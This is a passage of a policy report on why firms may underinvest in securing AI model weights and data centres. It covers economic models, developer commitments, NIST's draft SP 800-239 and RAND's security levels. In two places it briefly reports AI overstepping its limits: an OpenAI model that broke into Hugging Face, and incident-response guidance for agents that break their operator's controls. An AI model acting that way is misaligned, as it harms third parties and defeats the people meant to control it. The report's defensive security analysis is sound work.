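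The effectiveness of the spending matters even more. If each dollar were a hundredth as effective, which may be closer to the truth when the thief is a foreign intelligence service, the developer would do best to spend nothing extra, while the best amount for society as a whole would be $200 million. Gordon and Loeb find something similar with a different curve, on which very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that a sensible firm does not try. A developer could therefore protect its weights well against criminals and, for sound commercial reasons, make almost no special effort against states.

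Gordon and Loeb warn that they did not design their model for national assets or catastrophic losses. They assume a firm that cares only about the average outcome, and a more cautious firm would spend more. They also assume the firm can buy security in small amounts, which is hard when it means redesigning a building. For the two families of curves they study, the best level of spending never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss, so a modest security budget does not by itself show neglect.

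The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) accepts the general argument that costs to others "may lead to rational underinvestment" by private firms. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, objects that anyone who moves from a market failure to a case for regulation has to "courageously assume" that the government will fix the problem without causing new distortions. That is a fair objection to a badly designed mandate, but it does not refute the claim that firms underinvest.

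### Security that depends on the weakest firm

A firm's spending on security can be wasted if another firm holds the same secrets and protects them badly. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, compare this to a medieval city in which each family guards one stretch of the wall, so the city is only as safe as the stretch guarded by the laziest and most cowardly family.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models what happens when each party chooses its own effort. In the weakest-link case, the party that gains least from security relative to its cost sets the level for everyone, because the others gain nothing by doing more. If costs differ between parties, adding more parties makes the system less reliable. The supply chain behind an AI model fits this description fairly well, because a cloud host or maintenance contractor has much less to lose than the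 developer.

Some security work depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as when many companies test the same free software. Varian finds that in such cases the party with the most to gain relative to its cost does all the work, the rest free-ride, and the total effort is always too low.

The weakest-link argument has an important exception. Varian finds that parties with the same costs and benefits do not underinvest if they settle on the best of several possible outcomes, but they might not settle on it. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) shows that, over a wide range of costs and risks, identical firms can end up in one of two stable situations, in which either all of them invest in protection or none does.

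Suppose two firms each hold a copy of the same weights, and a theft from either would cost each firm $100 million. Each has a 20 per cent chance of a breach and can remove it by spending $18 million. If the other firm is already secure, the spending removes a 20 per cent risk of losing $100 million, which is worth $20 million, so the firm should pay. If the other firm is insecure, thieves may get the weights there anyway. The spending then cuts the risk only from 36 per cent to 20 per cent, which is worth $16 million, so the firm should not pay. Both firms would be better off if both paid, since each would spend $18 million instead of expecting to lose $36 million, but neither gains by paying first.

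Two firms could solve this with a contract. For a long chain of suppliers, Varian compares liability rules. Making firms pay whenever the system fails does not generally produce the right effort in the weakest-link case. A negligence rule works better. Under that rule, a firm that meets a stated level of care owes nothing, and one that falls short pays for the others' losses. The stated level also gives all the firms the same target. Someone has to define that level first, so this supports writing a good standard as well as enforcing one.

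### Buyers who cannot see what they are buying

Customers could reward secure companies by paying them more, but only if they could tell which ones were secure. Anderson and Moore apply the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 50 good used cars, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, worth $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart might offer the average price of $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell for that, so only bad cars remain on the market and the price falls towards $1,000. Software buyers are in much the same position, and often the seller doesn't know how secure the product is either.

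Buyers of AI computing have at least as much trouble. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* describes a list of the ten main security risks in AI data centres, compiled by the firm Lava Labs. One of the ten covers gaps in certification and providers' failure to be open about their security. The five most severe, which include tampered firmware and poor separation between customers, arise below the operating system and are difficult to detect, so a company that rents chips by the hour has little chance of finding them.

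Even a voluntary shared standard with independent audits would help here, but it would do less to prevent harm to outsiders. A hospital that uses a model has good reason to ask how the operator protects patients' records, but it usually won't pay extra to keep the model's weights from a foreign government.

### Races that reward speed

Being early is valuable in software because customers attract more customers. Anderson and Moore say that in many markets it is perfectly rational to "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A company trying to dominate a market also needs other firms to build on its product, and strict security makes that harder. It therefore tends to neglect security at first and add it once it dominates. This may be tolerable for software that the company can patch later, but later fixes do not protect model weights that someone has already stolen.

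AI developers seem to feel similar pressure. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of leading developers who described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by not wanting to slow progress. The chip shortage adds to the problem for data centres. According to SecurityWeek, operators of new sites often settle for processors that are less suited to the work and worse at isolating customers from one another.

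A company under competitive pressure can evidently still choose to slow down to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, did so in August 2026, when it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. But OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny at the time, after one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, and its main concern was to contain its own models. The pause is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do to prevent a theft that outsiders might never discover.

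### Why firms might spend enough anyway

The best argument against the theory is that the developer's own loss could be enormous. *AI Security Priorities* says the theft of a developer's weights could put its whole business at risk. In the worked example, a developer that stood to lose $1,800 million itself would spend the full $29 million without any law. A leading developer may be worth far more than $1,800 million.

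The argument that self-interest will lead developers to protect their models is persuasive for thefts that would ruin them commercially, such as one that let a rival sell the same model at half the price. But a foreign intelligence service might use stolen weights in secret without taking any of the developer's customers, and a criminal group might use them to attack other people. The thefts that worry governments most may therefore not be the ones that would cost the developer most.

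Customers also put some pressure on operators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, says that the company's security programme follows ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and three related standards. The company also undergoes SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor checks whether its controls worked over a period of months. Business customers commonly ask suppliers for this kind of evidence. It helps them avoid careless suppliers, but checking that staff followed the access rules does not test whether a state could get round them.

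Insurers could in principle do more to improve security by charging careless firms higher premiums, recommending better practices and, over time, collecting the data needed to price the risk accurately. Anderson and Moore found in 2006 that the cyber-insurance market was underdeveloped, partly because one flaw can hit many policyholders at once. Insurers charge more to guard against such linked losses, and many firms then go without cover.

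The market has had twenty years to grow since then, but there seems to be no public evidence on what insurers require from AI developers or how much they discount premiums for better protection of weights. Even a well-informed insurer would price only the losses it had agreed to cover. In the example, those are the developer's $200 million and any damages that outsiders could win in court. But a person harmed by a stolen model might struggle to prove where it came from.

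### What developers promise

Developers' public security commitments vary widely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting model weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is among the more detailed company policies. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections against misuse of its Claude models and theft of their weights. Anthropic first applied these protections to a released model in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had begun preparing them even though its latest model at the time did not need them, which was more than the minimum.

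However, the protections are aimed at a limited range of attackers. In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic said it would test the security part by whether weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers". The 2026 policy covers stronger attackers mainly in a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, the second-highest level, but itself commits to protection at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could automate AI research, it again recommends roughly SL4, but its own security commitments are to complete ambitious research projects and to log and analyse all critical development work.

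Anthropic explains the difference as a collective action problem. Its previous policy had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever competitors did. The company now argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. It says it cannot commit on its own to the industry-wide recommendations, but has promised to stay in line with them where it is confident other relevant developers are doing so.

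This is unusually direct evidence for the economists' argument, because a leading developer has published both what it will do alone and what it thinks everyone should do, and the second is more demanding. The evidence calls for some caution, because any company that wants to relax a promise has a reason to blame its rivals, and Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen. Anthropic also issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and revising a policy that quickly lets a firm respond to new dangers but also drop inconvenient promises.

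In a document it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, OpenAI promises to protect unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and a requirement that several people approve access. These controls are sensible, but the document is poor evidence of what the company would do without rules.

OpenAI's voluntary policy is its *Preparedness Framework*, whose April 2025 version sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. A model that reaches High triggers security controls, but the framework did not yet specify the responses to Critical, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of that version. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework and that a forthcoming system, Astra, might already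 have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Promises to protect against state attackers tend to be even vaguer. One developer assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says its controls will make theft extremely difficult for "non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". It gives no date for "eventually", and it will introduce the controls only when it sees evidence that its models are proficient at certain dangerous tasks. The assessors gave it 0 per cent for measurable security thresholds because it had not set any.

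### What outsiders can check

The most systematic test of voluntary promises covers an older set, the eight commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including one to protect unreleased weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Three questions covered weights: whether the company described its security practices, had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff who needed it.

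The average score for protecting weights was 17 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for all the commitments together. Eleven companies scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned about eight of the 48 available points between them.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, and a company may have good security reasons to keep quiet, so these numbers don't show that 11 companies left their weights unprotected. Several of the 16 do little model development, so the commitment hardly suited them. Meta scored zero, but it had published the weights of many of its models. The study is stronger evidence that buyers cannot see how good a company's security is. Researchers who reviewed hundreds of documents could not tell how most of these companies protected their weights, and an ordinary customer would be unlikely to do better.

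Operators may also fail to report breaches. OpenAI decided not to notify the authorities after a significant intrusion in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government, according to IAPS. That judgement may have been right, but government intelligence could have helped to check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that private developers lack the classified intelligence that governments have about foreign hackers. Other developers might also have learned from the attack, but OpenAI would have gained little from helping them.

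The OpenAI breach shows that a developer will sometimes keep a serious incident from the authorities when no law requires a report. A reporting duty would address that directly, whether or not the government also told companies which controls to install. The breach is weaker evidence that OpenAI spent too little on prevention, because well-defended organisations suffer breaches too, and the public account does not show what stronger security would have cost or whether it would have stopped the intruder.

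Some weaknesses may have little to do with incentives. Securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years even with a coordinated effort, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and companies may lack the resources or information to do it alone. If a developer is willing to pay for security but doesn't know how a particular intelligence service operates, government warnings might help it where a fine would not.

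Figures for security spending are hard to find. IAPS reports that US data centre companies increased their spending on physical assets by 40 per cent between 2022 and 2024 and planned to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres, but it does not say how much of this pays for security. Even a large security budget would not settle whether operators underinvest. Anderson and Moore describe how British banks once spent more on security than American ones and still suffered more fraud. American banks had to refund disputed card payments unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually blame the customer, so their staff became careless.

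Nobody appears to have measured the gap between what AI companies spend on security and what would be best for everyone. IAPS and the White House economists both inferred it from the harm that companies do not bear. Measuring it would require knowing current spending, how much extra spending reduces the chance of a theft, and how much harm a theft would do to outsiders. Companies could disclose their spending in confidence to an auditor. Official red teams could roughly estimate the reduction in risk by attacking repeatedly before and after a security upgrade.

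The harm to outsiders is much harder to estimate. Nuclear and electricity regulators can draw on past disasters, but Mitch and colleagues observe that there is little precedent in AI for a private company's security failure seriously harming society. Until there is more, any figure used in place of the example's $1,600 million will depend on a judgement about how dangerous stolen models could become.

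## Whether there is a standard ready to be mandated

A law that requires security has to refer to a standard that inspectors can check. Operators of AI data centres already undergo audits, but against standards designed for federal computers, offices and ordinary server halls. Guo and Tomlinson report a lack of established standards "specifically for AI data center security", and IAPS found the same. A government must either adopt a general standard now or wait for one of the draft AI standards to be finished.

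### What auditors check today

Five kinds of standard matter most. They cover different things, and a good result in one proves little about the others.

| Standard | What it covers | What a good result proves |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | More than 1,000 controls and refinements in 20 families, mainly for US federal systems | An assessor found the selected controls in place and an official accepted the remaining risk |
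| FedRAMP | Cloud services for federal agencies, using controls from SP 800-53 | The named service met the controls for its level of sensitivity |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation identifies and manages its security risks | The organisation has a working process within the scope stated on the certificate |
| SOC 2 | Controls a service company chooses to meet the US accounting profession's criteria | An accountant found the controls well designed and, in a Type II report, working over several months |
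| TIA-942 and EN 50600 | Buildings, power, cooling, cabling and physical security | The site has a certain level of redundancy and physical protection |

SP 800-53 is the most detailed of these, but many of its controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. One requires two people to approve certain actions, which the organisation chooses. A company that lists "deleting backups" and one that lists "reading model weights" can both comply, although only the second has addressed theft of the weights. NIST publishes low, moderate and high baselines that select controls according to how much harm a failure would do, but organisations must still fill in many of the blanks themselves.

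ISO/IEC 27001 gives companies even more freedom. The company assesses its own risks and chooses its controls, using the standard's annex of 93 as a checklist and explaining any it leaves out. It also chooses the scope, so a certificate may cover a company's head office and customer database but not its training cluster. SOC 2 has no pass mark. An accountant's report lists any controls that failed, but a customer who sees only a SOC 2 logo on a website does not know what the report contains.

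Facility standards deal mainly with equipment breakdowns. TIA, the US trade association behind TIA-942, describes four ratings. At Rating 3, staff can repair or replace any single item of power, cooling or cabling equipment while the computers keep running. At Rating 4, backup equipment takes over automatically. TIA-942 also covers physical security, but its main focus is power, cooling and cabling, so someone with an administrator's password could still steal a model from a Rating 4 site.

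In *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards*, TIA proposes to address these limits by combining standards for facilities, quality management and supply-chain security. It accepts that no single standard covers every situation. The combination would usefully bring suppliers into the audit, but TIA is recommending its own products.

### Why these standards fit AI clusters badly

The most direct comparison of these standards with AI systems is *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. The report examines where the assumptions behind widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, fail in a data centre that trains advanced models. It covers only sites with a single owner and a single user, which is the simplest case because unrelated customers don't share hardware.

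The foundation finds many of the standards' controls directly applicable to AI data centres, which need passwords, access reviews and logs like any other data centre. The problems with applying the standards start in the network that connects the accelerators.

Conventional network security concentrates on traffic entering and leaving a site, and divides the internal network into segments with checkpoints between them. During training, most traffic stays inside the site, because each accelerator calculates corrections to the weights from its share of the data, and all of them must combine their corrections before the next step. If 50,000 accelerators each send 400 gigabits per second, the total is 20,000 terabits per second, and inspecting it all would take 20,000 devices that each handle 1 terabit per second. These devices would also add delay, which the system's designers have worked hard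 to remove.

Much of this traffic also bypasses the places where security software usually runs. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* explains that data increasingly moves straight into an accelerator's memory without passing through the server's main processor. SP 800-53 calls for monitoring traffic at the outer boundary and at important points inside, but the foundation finds that such points "simply don't exist in accelerator fabrics". Encrypting the traffic would protect it from cable tapping but would also stop most monitoring tools from reading it, so a standard has to specify whether encryption or monitoring takes priority on each part of the network.

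Checkpoints cause a different problem, because every backup gives thieves another copy of the model to steal. Ordinary backup rules reward keeping several copies in distant places, which would have saved customers' data in Bahrain. The foundation finds that existing standards do not adequately cover the integrity of checkpoints or who may open them. It recommends treating checkpoint storage as some of the most privileged systems on the site.

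When security staff suspect an intrusion, they normally isolate the affected machines, which in a training cluster can stop the whole run. In a hypothetical cluster of 50,000 accelerators costing $2 an hour each, a three-day stoppage for an investigation would waste $7.2 million of computing time. Each day of training that the developer had to repeat because it no longer trusted the checkpoints would add $2.4 million. Losses of this size might make an engineer hesitate to raise an alarm on weak evidence. A standard could settle in advance who has the authority to stop a run and how strong the evidence must be.

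The foundation also found gaps outside the network:

- Electronic equipment gives off faint signals through the air and along power lines, and a well-equipped spy can sometimes recover information from them. Data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against this outside classified sites.
- State attackers make the building and its OT more important to defend.
- The industry has no common terms for events such as the theft of weights or the poisoning of a training run, so companies cannot easily report them in comparable ways.
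- Only a few firms make the main AI chips, so buyers have little power to demand changes to firmware. A mandate that made operators answer for chip firmware might ask for something they can't obtain, and might need to bind chip makers too.

This kind of analysis compares documents with a design, so it can show that a control does not apply to any part of an AI cluster, but not how often attackers exploit that gap.

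### Adapting a general standard or starting again

The foundation recommends an overlay, a published adaptation of a general catalogue of controls to one kind of system. The writers would start with SP 800-53's high baseline, set the values it leaves open to suit AI clusters, and add substitutes where a control cannot work as written. For example, if nobody can inspect traffic between accelerators, the overlay might require tighter limits on which programs can run on them.

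This approach saves a lot of work because many companies and their auditors already know the catalogue. The draft SL5 standard, which is meant to stop attacks by the most capable states, is also an overlay on SP 800-53. According to its developers' summary, published by the research training programme MATS, this format shows clearly what is new.

Some security specialists, including Steve Comer of RAND, doubt that adding controls to ordinary data centres will achieve enough. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) reports the lesson for security practitioners from a design exercise: the "general purpose + controls" approach has "limited upside". The design it describes looks more like a factory, with custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, tight restrictions on what can physically enter, and few people on site.

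The presentation's argument is persuasive for a site that only has to train one model in secret. It is hard to apply to a site that must answer millions of customers' questions, because that requires a network connection. The argument also comes from a set of slides, not a tested design. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an operator can reach any level of security by adding enough controls to a building designed for something else.

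### NIST's draft, zone by zone

NIST has begun by analysing the threats to AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, dated 27 July 2026, compares these centres with high-performance computing (HPC) systems, the supercomputers scientists use for work such as simulations. The draft uses the same four zones as NIST's existing analysis of threats to HPC systems, so the agency can reuse that work and concentrate on what is different about AI.

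For access, the biggest difference is the AI gateway, which receives outside requests and passes them to a server. Ordinary software can check whether a user has permission to open a particular record or call a particular function. Guo and Tomlinson find that these checks are often inadequate for prompts, because a prompt can ask for almost anything in everyday language. They recommend screening prompts before the model receives them, and logging queries with the answers so that operators can spot distillation. The logs would contain customers' private questions, so an eventual standard would also need rules on who may read the logs and when to delete them.

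Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware attacks among the most significant threats. Researchers have found flaws in baseboard management controllers that leak credentials or give an intruder full remote control. A tenant who rents a whole server and has complete access to it could also alter its start-up firmware and leave the change for the next tenant. The draft's recommendations include hardware that checks firmware, but they do not mention the management controllers by name. The Foundation for American Innovation is more specific and would isolate the management network, restrict access to the controllers and vet firmware suppliers.

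**Computing.** Operators run customers' jobs inside containers or virtual machines, which are software partitions that let one physical computer act as several. An attacker may break out of a partition into the underlying machine, or stay inside it and infer another customer's secrets from signs such as timing. Customers on shared hardware can also do damage by deliberately causing surges in power use or heat. Guo and Tomlinson recommend monitoring how customers use the system and how programs communicate inside it, but say the scale and speed of these sites make this very difficult.

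**Storage.** AI data centres take in large amounts of outside data and software, some of which may be malicious. In 2024 a criminal group called NullBulge poisoned legitimate code repositories on platforms including Hugging Face and GitHub. Guo and Tomlinson say that to trace such problems, operators need custody records that follow data from its arrival to "its ultimate influence on a model's weights". Tracking data after it arrives is ordinary record-keeping, but measuring its influence on the weights is largely a research problem. Training mixes the effects of vast numbers of documents in the same weights, and methods for separating them give only rough estimates. An auditor could therefore check that a company had kept records, but not that it had measured the influence correctly.

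Some threats cross all four zones. The draft has no separate recommendation for protecting the links between sites. It suggests monitoring and human approval of critical actions to guard against insiders. It also describes a method for handling hardware failures in which the surviving machines repeat only the lost part of a training step. This method also helps after an attack that disables a few servers.

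### How the hardware defences work

Two of the draft's proposals depend on special hardware. The simpler one is a hardware root of trust, a small component that checks programs before they run and that attackers cannot alter with software.

The check uses a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. When a server starts, the root of trust takes the hash of the first piece of firmware, that firmware takes the hash of the next program, and so on up to the operating system. Each step adds its measurement m to a protected register R by calculating

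new R = H(old R, m),

where H is the hash function. Software can add a measurement to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice or remove an earlier one. A malicious program that loads halfway through therefore cannot erase the record of its own arrival. The server can also refuse to run any program that lacks a valid signature from its maker.

Confidential computing uses such measurements to let a developer run a model on someone else's machine. The details vary between chips, but the usual sequence is as follows:

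1. The developer encrypts the weights before uploading them, so the operator stores a file it cannot read.
2. The server sets up an isolated area of memory, called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts its contents with a key that stays inside the chip.
3. The hardware measures the software in that area and signs the result with a secret key tied to the chip. It includes a random number that the developer has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old report.
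4. The developer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with the ones it expects.
5. If they match, the developer sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the isolated area.

The operator's own administrators should then be unable to read the weights, even with full control of the operating system. For large models, the protection has to cover the accelerators and the links between them as well as the main processor, because the weights pass through all of them.

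These checks prove which software is running but not that it is safe, so the hardware will protect an approved program even if that program has a flaw. The developer also has to trust the chip's maker, and someone with long physical access to the machine may find ways round the encryption. A requirement to "use confidential computing" would therefore be too vague for an auditor to apply unless it also specified which chips and firmware versions qualify, who checks the measurements, and what the operator must do when a manufacturer announces a flaw.

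Guo and Tomlinson pair this hardware with zero trust, a network design that checks identity and permission for every request, even from users and machines already inside the network. This should stop an intruder with one stolen password from moving freely through the site. They also claim in the draft that zero trust prevents theft of the model "even if one component is compromised". That depends on the component, because an intruder who controls the system that issues permissions can grant themselves access.

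### Turning a recommendation into a requirement

SP 800-239 is a gap analysis with a list of recommendations that it calls basic and not comprehensive. It leaves the building, OT, suppliers and staff to the parallel project. An inspector could not use it to pass or fail an operator, even for the computing environment. For example, it says operators of some high-security sites can limit the rate at which data enters and leaves, but it does not suggest a rate.

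One of its clearer recommendations is that people should check permissions, versions and approvals before a model goes into use. An auditable version might read:

*Before a production server loads a set of model weights, two authorised people must approve that exact set, identified by its hash. At least one must work outside the team that wants to release the model. Servers must refuse to load weights without both approvals. The operator must keep the records for two years in a place where the release team cannot change them.*

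The auditor also needs a test. She could choose servers at random, calculate the hash of the weights on each and look for the two approvals. She could then ask staff to load a file with one number changed and a second file with only one approval, and check that the servers reject both.

Even the number of servers an auditor samples matters. If 5 per cent of servers are running unapproved weights, a random sample of 30 will miss all of them with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. The auditor needs to sample 59 servers to bring that below 5 per cent. If the standard lets auditors set the sample size, and operators choose their auditors, the cheapest firm may well check only 10.

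Some of the controls that a standard would need already exist. Open Security Architecture, a community project, has matched SP 800-53 controls with a set of AI controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. For secure deployment, it finds that SP 800-53 covers standard configurations, change control and the development process, but has gaps in model versioning, rollback to earlier versions and checks on deployed models. An overlay could keep the general controls and add the missing ones.

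The harder questions are about policy. Someone has to decide whether each new version of a model needs approval, when a developer may make slight adjustments every day and may have to release an urgent safety fix at three in the morning. If the developer rents its servers, the standard must say whether the duty falls on the developer, which knows what it meant to release, or on the operator, which controls the machines. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the draft treats security as a shared responsibility but focuses more on what operators should do.

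The example requirement would prevent most accidents and stop one dishonest employee from secretly replacing a model. It would not stop an attacker who controls the server's firmware and makes the server report the approved hash while running something else. The root of trust is meant to detect this, so a standard for stronger attackers would have to combine it with the example requirement. A complete standard needs this kind of detail for dozens of controls.

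### The July workshop and the standards behind it

On 22 and 23 July 2026, just before releasing the draft, NIST held an online workshop with the Pentagon's supercomputing programme. NIST's web page for the event, *Securing AI Data Center*, describes it as part of an effort to develop standards for secure AI data centres. The organisers wanted to hear what industry, government and academia needed, which suggests that they had not yet decided what the standards would contain.

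The NIST (2026) agenda includes two talks on documents that could matter more for a mandate than SP 800-239. Jair Aguirre of RAND presented a "RAND SL3 Standard", and Bennett Tomlinson, Guo's co-author, presented an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" from CAISI.

SL3 is the middle of RAND's five levels and aims to stop organised criminals and malicious insiders. It is also roughly the baseline in RAND's model of a government mandate, so a finished SL3 standard could supply the detail such a law would need. However, neither document's text appears to be public, and a talk title does not show whether the controls are specific enough to audit. Legislators should be reluctant to refer to a standard they haven't seen, and companies cannot plan a building around one.

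The workshop addressed some of what SP 800-239 omits. One of its four discussion groups covered construction, OT, and physical and personnel security, and another covered the supply chain. A University of Bristol speaker described using the Cyber Assessment Framework, a general guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for an AI supercomputer. Operators can evidently adapt a general framework without waiting for an AI standard, although each then decides for itself what matters.

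Industry is working on physical security separately. In July 2026 the Security Industry Association (2026), whose members sell security products and services, issued principles for data centres. More detailed guidance is still to come. Jim Black, who chairs the association's data centre board, described the principles as the foundation for "upcoming work" on best practices.

### After the comment period

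The comment period for SP 800-239 closed on 25 September 2026. By early December, NIST did not appear to have published a final version or a revised draft. Standards bodies often need many months to deal with comments, so this is not a sign of trouble.

In October, CAISI, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, published a related document with two security agencies. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, including telling the government about incidents.

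The Foundation for American Innovation asked in February for a shared list of AI incidents with plans for responding to them. The October document partly meets that request, covering incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's controls without instructions from anyone. Its definition excludes actions that an attacker directs, so it would not cover a foreign agency hijacking an agent to steal weights. The practices may well help a company notice such a theft, because monitoring and preserved evidence are useful in both cases, but they do not replace a data centre standard.

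NIST's supercomputer work gives some idea of how long the next stage might take. The agency published its analysis of threats to supercomputers in 2024. NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2025), which turns that kind of analysis into controls, came out as a draft in May 2025, and the agency later extended the comment period to August. If NIST finishes the AI analysis in 2027 and needs a similar interval, a draft overlay might appear in 2028. It could come sooner, because much of the HPC overlay should carry over, or later, because AI hardware changes fast and more companies have money at stake.

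Once the controls are written, somebody has to test whether they work at full scale. The Institute for Progress recommends that defence and intelligence agencies, CAISI and government-funded research centres agree guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. A trial could show that a control slows training badly or that staff quietly work around it. Finding this out at one site would be much cheaper than after every operator had spent money to comply.

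### What a government could require now

Voluntary NIST documents often become compulsory through government contracts. Wiley Rein's lawyers point out that SP 800-53 already applies to contractors through federal procurement rules and FedRAMP, and they expect that agencies may do the same with the finished SP 800-239. The firm earns fees helping companies comment on NIST drafts, so it has some interest in stressing their importance, but the precedent does exist. Officials should not copy SP 800-239 into contracts as it stands, because a clause that only required compliance with it would give contractors little idea of what to build and the government little chance of proving a breach.

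A legislature could instead require the high baseline of SP 800-53 for the largest sites, plus a few additions from the foundation's interim advice: isolating the management network, restricting access to checkpoints, and preparing a response plan for stolen weights. Auditors already know how to test most of these measures. The measures would probably stop some intrusions that start with a stolen password or a forgotten account, including at the weaker operators that have made no public promises.

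Such a law would carry the risks of box-ticking and obsolescence that Schuett and colleagues associate with detailed rules. An operator could pass its audit even if nobody was monitoring the accelerator network. The law could reduce both risks by setting a date for replacing the interim rules and by requiring operators to report which controls they could not apply and what they did instead. NIST would then learn where the general controls fail in working data centres. For its draft, it has so far had to infer this largely from how the centres are designed.

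This would be a reasonable starting point for protection against criminals and careless staff, but not against foreign intelligence services, because no existing audit shows that a commercial AI data centre can keep them out.

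## What it would take to keep out a state attacker

A company that updates its software, checks who has access and trains its staff can keep out most of the people who might try to break in. But a foreign intelligence service can stockpile flaws that software makers don't yet know about, blackmail an engineer, tap a cable, or alter a machine before it reaches the building. It can also reuse its tools against many targets, so each extra attack costs far less than the tools did. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

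### RAND's five levels

The same RAND report introduced the five security levels. Each has a benchmark, which lists the measures that the researchers judged to be roughly the minimum for stopping a given kind of attacker. From SL2 upwards, each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor login, regular updates, access logs |
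| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Access to weights only through a restricted interface, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
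| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The researchers listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the site. They asked experts how feasible each method would be for each kind of attacker, then assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it counters. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states, so a company could defend itself well against criminals without preparing for them.

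The independent layers are meant to keep the weights safe if one layer fails. Suppose an attacker has an even chance of getting through any one layer. Two layers would then let through 25 per cent of attempts, four about 6 per cent, and eight about 0.4 per cent. An attacker who made ten separate attempts would have a 48 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against four layers and a 4 per cent chance against eight. But the layers are much less independent than they look if an administrator can switch off several at once, and a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server bypasses them all.

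SL4 and SL5 both concern states, so a law requiring protection "against state attackers" would have to specify which level. Even SL5 does not guarantee security, since RAND defines it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". In 2024, the researchers considered SL5 impossible at the time and expected that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

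The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the top two levels, SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. Little public evidence exists to settle these disagreements, because most advanced operations stay secret. A regulator that made SL4 or SL5 compulsory would therefore enforce expert judgement that nobody has tested in public. RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

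Several groups have refined the 2024 levels, but nothing has replaced them. RAND has been developing a separate SL3 standard, and the SL5 Task Force has drafted one for the top level. A newer RAND report adds five matching levels for algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. Insights are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, whereas a developer can keep weights in a few well-guarded places.

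The 2024 levels cover only the theft or copying of weights, so a site could meet SL5 and still be easy to disable. Meeting them would not have helped Amazon in Bahrain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats location as a security decision in its own right and examines which assets and workloads governments should allow in which countries.

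### Side channels, tampered hardware and hidden exits

IAPS identifies three neglected threats. They exploit features of AI hardware, require a state's resources, or fall between the responsibilities of several suppliers.

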